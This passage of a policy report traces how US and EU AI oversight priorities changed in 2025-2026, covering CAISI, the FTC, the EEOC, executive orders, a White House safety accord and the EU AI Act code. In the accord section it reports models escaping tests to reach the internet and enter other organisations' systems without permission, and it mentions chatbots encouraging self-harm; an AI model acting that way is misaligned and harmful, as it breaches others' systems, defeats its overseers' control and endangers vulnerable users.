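The first documented change in the institute's agenda came in March. The institute ran a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and charities, and each member signed a research agreement with NIST. Wired reported that a new version of the agreement no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness. In the old version, NIST had encouraged members to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models. In the new one, it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" and dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin.

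On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but he kept the institute's central job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models. He told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and to compare American AI with that of rivals. That autumn, CAISI evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models for security flaws, as well as cost, performance and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives.

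| Risk | Document before 2025 | Document in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Joint model tests, November 2024 | CAISI announcement, June | Kept |
| Biological weapons | Joint model tests, November 2024 | CAISI announcement, June | Kept |
| Chemical weapons | National security taskforce announcement, November 2024 | CAISI announcement, June | Kept |
| Discrimination by models | Original consortium agreement | Revised agreement, March | Dropped |
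| Deceptive synthetic content | Original consortium agreement | Revised agreement, March | Dropped |
| Loss of human control | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Not among the examples in the CAISI announcement | Less prominent |
| "Ideological bias" | None | Revised agreement, March | Added |
| Hidden flaws in foreign models | None | CAISI announcement, June | Added |

Loss of control is the hardest row to classify. The 2023 order listed evasion of human control among the dangers that defined a powerful "dual-use" model. Lutnick's examples left it out, but a month later the White House's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a part in research on controlling AI systems.

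When the government replaces a phrase in an agreement, both the deletion and the new words show partners what it will value, and they are likely to adjust their proposals. "Ideological bias" suggests tests of a model's political opinions, whereas the earlier agreement was about whether a model treated people worse because of traits such as race, sex or age. The deletion doesn't prove that anyone stopped a project, since a university can keep studying bias with other money.

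Work on jobs and privacy fared better than work on fairness. Under the Action Plan, the Labor Department was to set up a research hub on AI and the workforce, so jobs stayed on the agenda, though with more emphasis on measurement and retraining than on protecting workers from their employers' software. In March 2025, six weeks after the order's repeal, NIST published the final differential privacy guidance that the order had required. The guidance was already nearly finished at the time of the repeal and had no obvious political opponents.

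### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. Biden's order could only encourage it to act on AI, because the order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators, but the commission had already begun to do so. In December 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. The chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and did so more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In September 2024 the commission announced five cases against companies accused of using AI to deceive people or helping others to do so.

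Trump made Andrew Ferguson, already a commissioner, chair of the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025. The Action Plan later told the commission to review its earlier investigations and orders, and to seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the commission cancelled its order against Rytr, one of the five companies it had acted against the previous year. Rytr's software could write detailed customer reviews with little input from the user. Ferguson had voted against the case when it began, arguing that the commission was punishing the company because other people might misuse its tool. The commission also took down some of its Biden-era posts about AI's risks to consumers.

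The commission continued to bring false advertising cases. In April 2025 it accused Workado of claiming that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, when tests had put it at 53% on general text. In August it sued Air AI over promises that customers could earn large sums with its sales software. Neither case required a new legal theory about AI, and Republicans and Democrats have long supported action against businesses that lie to customers.

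The largest new subject was children. On 11 September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Snap, to explain how they test and monitor the effects on children and teenagers of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. The commission used its power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can therefore compel answers about a present harm, while CAISI, which studies possible catastrophes, has to rely on agreements.

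Lawsuits by bereaved parents had brought companion chatbots wide publicity over the previous year. The lawsuits and the broad political support for protecting children explain the subject's rise better than early investment or security does. The commission had no large team devoted to chatbots, and they aren't a matter of national security. Congress gave the FTC another new duty with the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The FTC enforces the act's requirement that platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

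Under Biden, the commission had treated biased software as a possible harm to consumers. In a December 2025 order, Trump criticised Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms and told the commission to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. He was asking it to consider whether some remedies for bias were themselves unlawful.

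### The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces laws against discrimination at work, and in 2021 it started an initiative on fairness in hiring software. In 2023 it settled its first case over such software, with iTutorGroup, for $365,000. The company's software had automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The EEOC also published guidance that year on disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral screens out one group more than another without a good business reason.

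Suppose a program passes 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths that American officials use as a rough warning sign of disparate impact. The difference may be unintentional, and no applicant can see it from a single rejection. Disparate impact is therefore especially important for AI, because a model can learn such a pattern from old hiring records.

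In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) removed its AI guidance from its website. That same month President Trump dismissed two of its three Democratic commissioners, which left it without a quorum for major decisions until October. In April Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The Associated Press reported in September that by the end of the month the EEOC would close its remaining complaints based only on disparate impact.

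Federal law still prohibits disparate impact, and workers can sue without the EEOC's help. In May 2025, a judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to proceed as a group in a case against Workday, which makes hiring software. The EEOC also continued to enforce the ban on intentional discrimination, which would still cover software with an explicit age limit like iTutorGroup's. Its new leaders gave priority to other subjects, such as bias against American workers and diversity programs they considered unlawful.

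The EEOC is useful evidence about crowding out because it doesn't test frontier models, so it couldn't have moved staff from biased hiring software to biological weapons. Yet it abandoned its most important kind of AI fairness work within months of NIST's revised agreement. The most likely explanation for both changes is that the administration opposed this kind of work across agencies. Frontier testing at NIST may still have taken some attention from bias before 2025, but the 2025 cuts would probably have happened without it.

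### The order and the export controls of June 2026

In early 2026 the federal government still had no formal process for reviewing new models before release, but CAISI did test them. Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models voluntarily since 2024, and many of the other leading developers later did the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours limited government.

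Trump's order of 2 June, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), was mainly about cybersecurity. It told agencies to strengthen their own systems, create a clearing house for software flaws, and hire more specialists. It also called for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

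The order covers models based only on their cyber skill, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens wouldn't qualify. The order's section on crime is similarly narrow, directing prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers or to commit other crimes during a break-in. It doesn't cover a fraudster who clones a voice to deceive a pensioner without hacking anything.

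The order doesn't name CAISI, and gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the agency for infrastructure security. It also states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the benchmark is nonetheless the foundation a mandatory system would need, because it lets officials measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

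Ten days later, officials acted without waiting for the benchmark. They used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of the company's Mythos 5. Anthropic had to pull both models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action arbitrary and reported that officials had followed no formal test or agreed threshold. It said a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, had apparently triggered the action.

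The legal basis was also uncertain. American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog casts doubt on whether this theory applies to a model's future answers, since they don't exist yet. Officials might have had a better option if models had been on the list of controlled goods. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. When the administration wanted to stop foreigners from using a model about a year later, it had to rely on the export theory instead.

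Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was soon waiting for government approval too. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary in name only. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters a great deal to Britain, because the White House had asked companies in September to withhold new models from the British institute and reversed the request only in October.

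The secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude about the agenda. The public order uses cyberattack as the test for coverage, but the framework could also include biology or loss of control, and reviewers might look at risks that no document mentions.

### The accord, the task force and the auditors

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls should cover models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign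 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

That last item was a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The president had now signed a document that included a risk CAISI's founding announcement hadn't listed.

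The White House also created a task force, which adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use science, and model control and accountability. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. Ferguson is a vice chair, so the task force includes at least one official with experience of consumer protection.

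The task force's members disagree about how much oversight they want. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the treasury secretary and Trump's chief of staff had encouraged some oversight, while another vice chair, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, was wary of rules that might slow developers down. Scott Kupor, also a vice chair, suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among several agencies, as Biden's order did. He planned to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries first. Civil rights groups and trade unions weren't on that initial list, so the task force may hear much less about hiring software than the AI Safety Institute did at its listening session.

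In December the six companies agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same date. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

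Companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. A company that hires a cybersecurity firm will probably get standards that such a firm can check, and the first audits may become the model for later ones. If Congress turns the accord into law, which its text allows for, these early choices could last much longer than a voluntary pledge would. Audits could still cover discrimination, but a company would have to add it voluntarily.

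The June order, the accord and the task force's charter all mention cyberattacks. The accord and the charter also mention biological risks and, if alignment counts as part of it, control over models. None of the three names discrimination, job losses, privacy or the concentration of power among the risks to be assessed, so the new system of model reviews and company audits has no stated reason to cover them. The FTC, the Labor Department and the courts still deal with some of these subjects.

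### Why frontier testing survived

Early investment alone does not explain why frontier testing was better protected than work on bias. By January 2025 the institute had expert staff, test methods and agreements with two leading developers, and closing it would have wasted them. But frontier testing was barely a year old, and NIST had been working on bias for longer. In 2019 it published tests in which many facial recognition programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, and in 2022 it published a long report on bias in AI.

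Another explanation is that frontier testing suited an administration that cared about national security. This closely fits the list of risks in the CAISI announcement. But it doesn't explain why the administration withdrew the export category for model weights, or why it ended the requirement that developers report their training plans and safety tests, which was also a security measure. In 2025, security work seems to have avoided being cut mainly when it was voluntary for American companies.

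The institute's survival in 2025 came before most of the alarming incidents, so new events explain it poorly. They explain the decisions of 2026 much better, when the same president who had repealed Biden's order sought early access to models, restricted one company's products and signed an accord that mentioned alignment. No election came between the repeal and these decisions, so the political cycle can't explain the change by itself.

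| Work | Begun before 2025 | National security purpose | Prominent new events | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary frontier testing | Yes | Yes | Mainly in 2026 | Kept, then expanded |
| Compulsory reports on training | Yes | Yes | No | Ended in January 2025 |
| NIST work with partners on fairness | Yes | No | No | Dropped in March 2025 |
| Differential privacy guidance | Yes | No | No | Published in March 2025 |
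| FTC study of companion chatbots | No | No | Yes | Begun in September 2025 |

The privacy guidance suggests that a project already under way can survive a change of president when nobody powerful objects to it. Work on fairness was also under way, but it had powerful opponents and stopped. Frontier testing was under way too, and it had supporters who cared about security and a form that companies accepted. Most plausibly, political approval decided what could continue, early investment made testing easy to continue, and the events of 2026 gave officials a reason to do more.

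The record can't show how much each cause contributed, because frontier testing benefited from all three and there was only one change of administration to observe. The causes also affected one another. CAISI's earlier tests may have helped officials recognise the dangers of 2026, so some of the "new events" might have looked less important without the early investment. But an administration worried about cyberattacks in 2026 might have built a testing team from nothing even if it had closed the institute a year earlier. It could have hired from the companies and Britain's institute, though it would have lost months.

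Better evidence would come from memos officials wrote in the first half of 2025, when they were deciding whether to keep the institute. If they focused on the contracts and staff they would lose, early investment mattered. If they considered only what the institute could do about China and cyberattacks, its agreements and test methods may have been a convenience they would have been willing to replace.

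## Institutional records from the European Union

The AI Office, the European Union's oversight body for AI, has much less freedom to choose its agenda than the British or American institute. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its main tasks come from the AI Act of 2024. Changing those tasks normally requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet. If a statute keeps an oversight body working on risks that no longer attract much attention, there should be evidence of it in the AI Office's records.

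### Two agendas in one law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It allowed a longer list of "high-risk" uses only if the supplier managed the risks, examined its data for bias, kept records and made human oversight possible. The list mostly addressed present harms and included software for choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit, grading students, helping the police and assessing asylum claims, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices.

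A model with many uses didn't fit this design, because it has no single purpose to classify. Governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. They discussed duties for "general-purpose" AI during 2022, and the Council adopted a position that included some of them six days after the chatbot's release. Parliament added its own version in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, but the final deal in December included them. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

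The negotiators put these duties in a new chapter and left most of the 2021 list unchanged, so the AI Office started work in 2024 with two agendas.

| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Commission proposal of 2021 | Negotiations in 2022 and 2023 |
| What decides coverage | A system's purpose | A model's abilities |
| Typical risks | Discrimination, wrongful decisions, unsafe products | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |
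| Who writes the details | European standards bodies | Experts appointed by the Commission |
| Who enforces | Mostly national authorities | The AI Office alone |
| Original start | August 2026, or August 2027 for products | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

A single product can fall under both national authorities and the AI Office. If a recruitment firm in Lyon uses an OpenAI model to build a program that ranks CVs, French officials check the program and the AI Office oversees the model. If the program is unfair because of something the model learned in training, the firm has a legal duty to address the bias but may be unable to remove it.

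### How the code of practice chose its systemic risks

The Act doesn't list the systemic risks that developers must assess. It leaves the details to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to techUK (2025). The experts published three drafts and a final version in eight months. In the table, "optional" means that developers have to assess a risk in full only if they decide that it is systemic.

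| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Large-scale manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
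| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required, but narrower | Optional | Optional |
| Privacy | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Open question | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included a sixth required risk, the use of AI to speed up AI research, which the next draft made part of the loss-of-control risk. The drafters also asked for advice on what should count as a systemic risk. The digital rights group CDT (2024) suggested dropping the words "large-scale" and "illegal" from the discrimination risk, partly because a test of scale could leave out small minorities, whom discrimination law most needs to protect.

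The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept both words, excluded deliberate misuse from the discrimination risk, and published the criteria behind its list. A systemic risk should be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact. The other criteria were whether the harm could arrive quickly, spread or be hard to reverse, whether major international reports recognised the risk, and whether anyone had shown that parts of it could be assessed. The last criterion is reasonable, since a company can't run a test that nobody knows how to design. But it favours risks that already have testers, so the subjects that safety institutes chose in 2023 had an advantage when Europe drew up its list a year later.

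In the third draft, assessing the risk of discrimination became optional. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' reason, which was that other laws deal with such risks better. The drafters named the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the GDPR, and the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets.

Much of the dispute was about the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under the Act, such a risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, but the drafters gave most weight to the capability requirement. On their reading, discrimination is hard to include, because a crude program for sorting CVs can discriminate against thousands of people without any advanced capability. CDT emphasised fundamental rights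 but also tried to meet the drafters' test, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better and yet were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is the right kind of evidence because it connects the harm to capability, though it covers only one form of prejudice.

CDT also argued that the other laws would leave gaps. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the firm in Lyon but not to the developer of the underlying model.

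Other participants agreed that the third draft was a step backwards. CAIDP, a policy group that sat on three of the four working groups, warned that it moved away from the spirit of the Act. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission's vice-president for technology, objected to the downgrading of risks to fundamental rights and risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images. Not all AI companies preferred the frontier list. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, repeated its objections to the selected risks and said it wanted developers to concentrate on more immediate concerns.

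The experts who wrote the safety chapter urged the Commission to apply the systemic risk duties only to risks specific to frontier AI, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be covered and warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the Act's computing threshold.

The required list had no fixed length, so no other risk displaced discrimination. The drafters excluded it because of how they read a definition, much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn. The exclusion still had a large practical effect, because under the third draft a developer had to define an unacceptable level for each required risk, while outside assessors did not have to check any risks beyond those the developer had selected. The final code mentions non-discrimination and privacy among the subjects that developers should consider.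 It also mentions concentration of power, which the British and American institutes' lists do not.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The code's drafters had left discrimination to the high-risk rules. In November 2025, four months after the final code, the Commission proposed delaying those rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026 after two failed rounds of talks, as reported in The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

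| Duty | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose model duties | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, December 2026 for existing ones |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
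| High-risk AI in products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains the split date for marking content. ComplexDiscovery (2026) notes that the omnibus did not change the AI Office's August 2026 enforcement date. The Office could therefore start fining developers of general-purpose models 16 months before any national authority can enforce the rules on hiring software.

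The delay also widens a permanent exemption. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before their start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that launches a CV-ranking program in October 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version in 2028, and for years afterwards, without meeting the rules. Under the original timetable, the program would have had to comply from its first day. Companies update software often, so many systems may lose the exemption, but that will depend on what regulators count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

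Other amendments increased attention to present harms. The omnibus lets more companies use sensitive data, such as race, to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. EU law restricts the use of such data, but a company can't tell whether its hiring software rejects Black applicants more often unless it knows which applicants are Black. The omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a developer builds on its own model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would now be responsible for it, so the Office's two agendas overlap more than before.

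### Whether the delay favoured frontier risks

The duties for the most advanced models, which address frontier risks, started on time, but the duties for hiring, credit and policing, which address present harms, were delayed. Officials may have put frontier risks first, but the two sets of rules also differed in how ready they were.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar reason. This explanation fits the pattern. The thirteen experts who wrote the code for general-purpose models could finish it without getting everyone to agree, and they were only about ten weeks late. The standards for high-risk systems had to go through committees that work by consensus, and missed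 their original deadline of April 2025 by more than a year. By August 2026, developers of general-purpose models had detailed guidance, but suppliers of hiring software did not.

Officials kept the existing bans, added a new one and made it easier to look for bias, which they would have had little reason to do if they had simply wanted to put frontier risks ahead of present harms. They also delayed the rules for medical devices and other products, where the main danger is physical injury.

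Missing standards don't fully explain the changes to the law, however. The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules should start once standards or other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law uses those as fixed start dates. This makes planning easier, but if the standards are finished in early 2027, companies will still have most of a year without the duties. Missing standards also don't explain why lawmakers reduced paperwork for mid-sized companies or moved most rules for AI in machinery to a separate law.

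A wish to cut companies' costs explains these changes better, and officials stated it openly. The European Commission began its explanation of the proposal with competitiveness and lighter regulation, and repeated the point in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), its statement on the May deal. The Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council welcomed lower administrative costs, while critics thought lawmakers had given in to pressure from businesses, according to DW. The readiness of the rules probably determined which duties were delayed, and concern about costs helped determine for how long.

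Work on frontier models could still have contributed to the delay in the high-risk rules if it occupied officials who would otherwise have prepared them. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. But the committees writing the standards and the ministries setting up national authorities were not using the AI Office's safety staff. Evidence of crowding out would have to show that the Office moved people from the guidelines to general-purpose models.

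The experts behind the code described almost the opposite problem. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they wrote that the AI Office's staff constantly had urgent deadlines to meet, so nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. Like the EPA's staff, the AI Office's staff did the work that had deadlines.

### Grok and the ban on sexualised images

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs and make sexualised images of women and children, often in public replies to the original photographs. The Commission's omnibus proposal, published weeks earlier, contained no new prohibition, but the deal reached in May added one. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reported that the ban came in the wake of the Grok scandal.

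The ban can apply to general chatbots as well as apps designed to undress people in images. A company may not sell or offer an AI system that lacks adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Using any system to make such images is also illegal. The law's preamble refers to the spread of "nudification" applications and an urgent need to prohibit them, but it doesn't name Grok.

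The sequence suggests that the scandal changed the statute, but the idea predated it. The code's first drafters had asked how to treat intimate images in November 2024, and campaigners had protested when the third draft left the subject optional. xAI, Grok's developer, had signed the code's safety chapter in the summer of 2025, which committed it to assess cyberattack and weapons risks in detail but not necessarily harm from intimate images. Politicians also claimed credit for the ban. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* (2026) reports that one of Parliament's lead negotiators called it a key part of Parliament's mandate. Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* reports that an Irish minister said Ireland and other member states had pushed for it.

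This is close to what Kingdon would expect from a focusing event. Specialists had already identified the problem, the scandal gave politicians a reason to act, and a bill amending the relevant law was already before them. If the scandal had broken in August 2026, after the omnibus passed, a ban would have needed a new Commission proposal and might have taken years. Because the bill was still open, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the scandal. By comparison, the rules on hiring software will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

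The ban didn't obviously take anything away from frontier work. It may have helped the delay pass, because members of Parliament who disliked postponing the high-risk rules could vote for a package that also protected women and children. Hiring discrimination had no event comparable to Grok's altered photographs, which anyone could see. A rejected applicant seldom sees how a program treated the other applicants.

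### How existing powers selected the ChatGPT case

Regulators can act on AI without an AI law. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, more than two years before the AI Act's duties for such models took effect. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks.

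The Garante enforces the GDPR, so its case covered only possible breaches of that law. It considered whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, had told people what it was doing, and had kept young children off the service. It also alleged that OpenAI had failed to notify the Garante of the leak, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The case could not have included the chatbot's effect on employment or its knowledge of chemistry, however serious either was.

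The leak seems to have prompted this case, and complaints similarly affect which problems regulators take up. In 2024 the campaign group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI would not correct it. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so ChatGPT's tendency to produce false information became a matter for a privacy regulator, which would not have happened if the mistake had been about a chemical reaction.

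The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December, mainly over the legal basis for training and the lack of transparency, as reported in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. The court found that the Garante had lost jurisdiction when OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, according to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*.

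Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ChatGPT case as the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe on generative AI. General powers let one authority put ChatGPT on its agenda within days, but three years later no penalty remained. The ruling also gives Ireland's authority much more influence. If that authority is short of staff or has other priorities, a problem with an Irish-based company's chatbot can wait even when authorities elsewhere think it urgent.

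The AI Office will now also get cases from outside. Under the omnibus, it can act on complaints about the systems it supervises. National authorities can also ask it to investigate a company, and it must say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. It doesn't have to open a case, so it should keep more control over its agenda than the data protection authorities, which must handle every complaint.

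### What a statutory duty protects

Work on bias survived better in European law than on the British and American institutes' agendas. Kyle excluded it from the British institute with a letter, and officials dropped fairness from NIST's research agreements by revising a document. In Europe, lawmakers needed eight months and three rounds of negotiation to change the high-risk rules, and they postponed the duties instead of repealing them. Companies that sell hiring software still have a deadline for making new products comply, and opponents of another delay could fight it in a public vote.

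A risk's place on the agenda is less secure where the statute leaves the choice to someone else. Within four months, the drafters of the code changed discrimination from a required risk to an optional one, and Parliament never voted on the change. They could do this because the Act mentioned fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk but did not require every developer to test for discrimination.

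Enforcement also depends on staff. The experts who drafted the code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. Under the omnibus, the Office is to receive "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process. It can recover the cost of enforcement from companies that break the rules, but fines go into the EU's general budget. National authorities will do most of the work on high-risk uses, and many of the data protection authorities that the Fundamental Rights Agency studied already lacked the staff for their legal tasks.

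The postponed high-risk rules won't help someone whom a biased program rejects in 2026, though older equality and privacy laws still apply. Postponing the rules will differ in practice from abandoning them only if they start in December 2027. Under the omnibus's preamble, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time, but a preamble isn't binding. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

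## Incident reports and model tests as sources of priorities

The drafters of Europe's code of practice favoured systemic risks that someone had already shown how to assess. Few oversight bodies have written down such a rule, but evidence affects their agendas too, because officials need it when they ask ministers for staff. Evidence about AI is fairly easy to get from incident databases, which record past harm, and model tests, which measure what an AI system could do. Both cover some risks much better than others.

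### How incident databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on people who send in reports, mostly news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit cases they happen to read about rather than searching systematically, and human editors decide whether each case qualifies.

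The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model then sorts the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant stories. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID held 1,460 incidents.

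The OECD total is larger partly because the monitor can count an event more than once. It reliably links articles only if they appear within four days of each other, so a death, a lawsuit over it six months later and a settlement could be counted as three incidents. It also picks up articles that describe a general pattern rather than a particular event.

Mengesha and colleagues investigated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They then estimated how many such conversations took place and how many went badly, mainly from OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations and on how well its models handled them. By their estimate, the number that went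 badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the total tripled, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third.

An official could therefore cite the same paper to report a nearly tenfold rise, two extra cases, a rise of two-thirds or a marked improvement. The last two figures are rough because they assume other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but they are still closer to what a regulator needs to know than a count of news stories.

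The same researchers' counts for other harms vary enormously.

| Harm | Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm, US | AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, US | OECD monitor entries | 8 | 77 |
| AI-assisted attacks that caused data breaches at large financial firms | AIID entries | 1 | 2 |
| AI-assisted attacks that caused data breaches at large financial firms | OECD monitor entries | 3 | 4 |
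| Driverless car crashes with injury or damage, US | Compulsory company reports | 537 | 1,021 |

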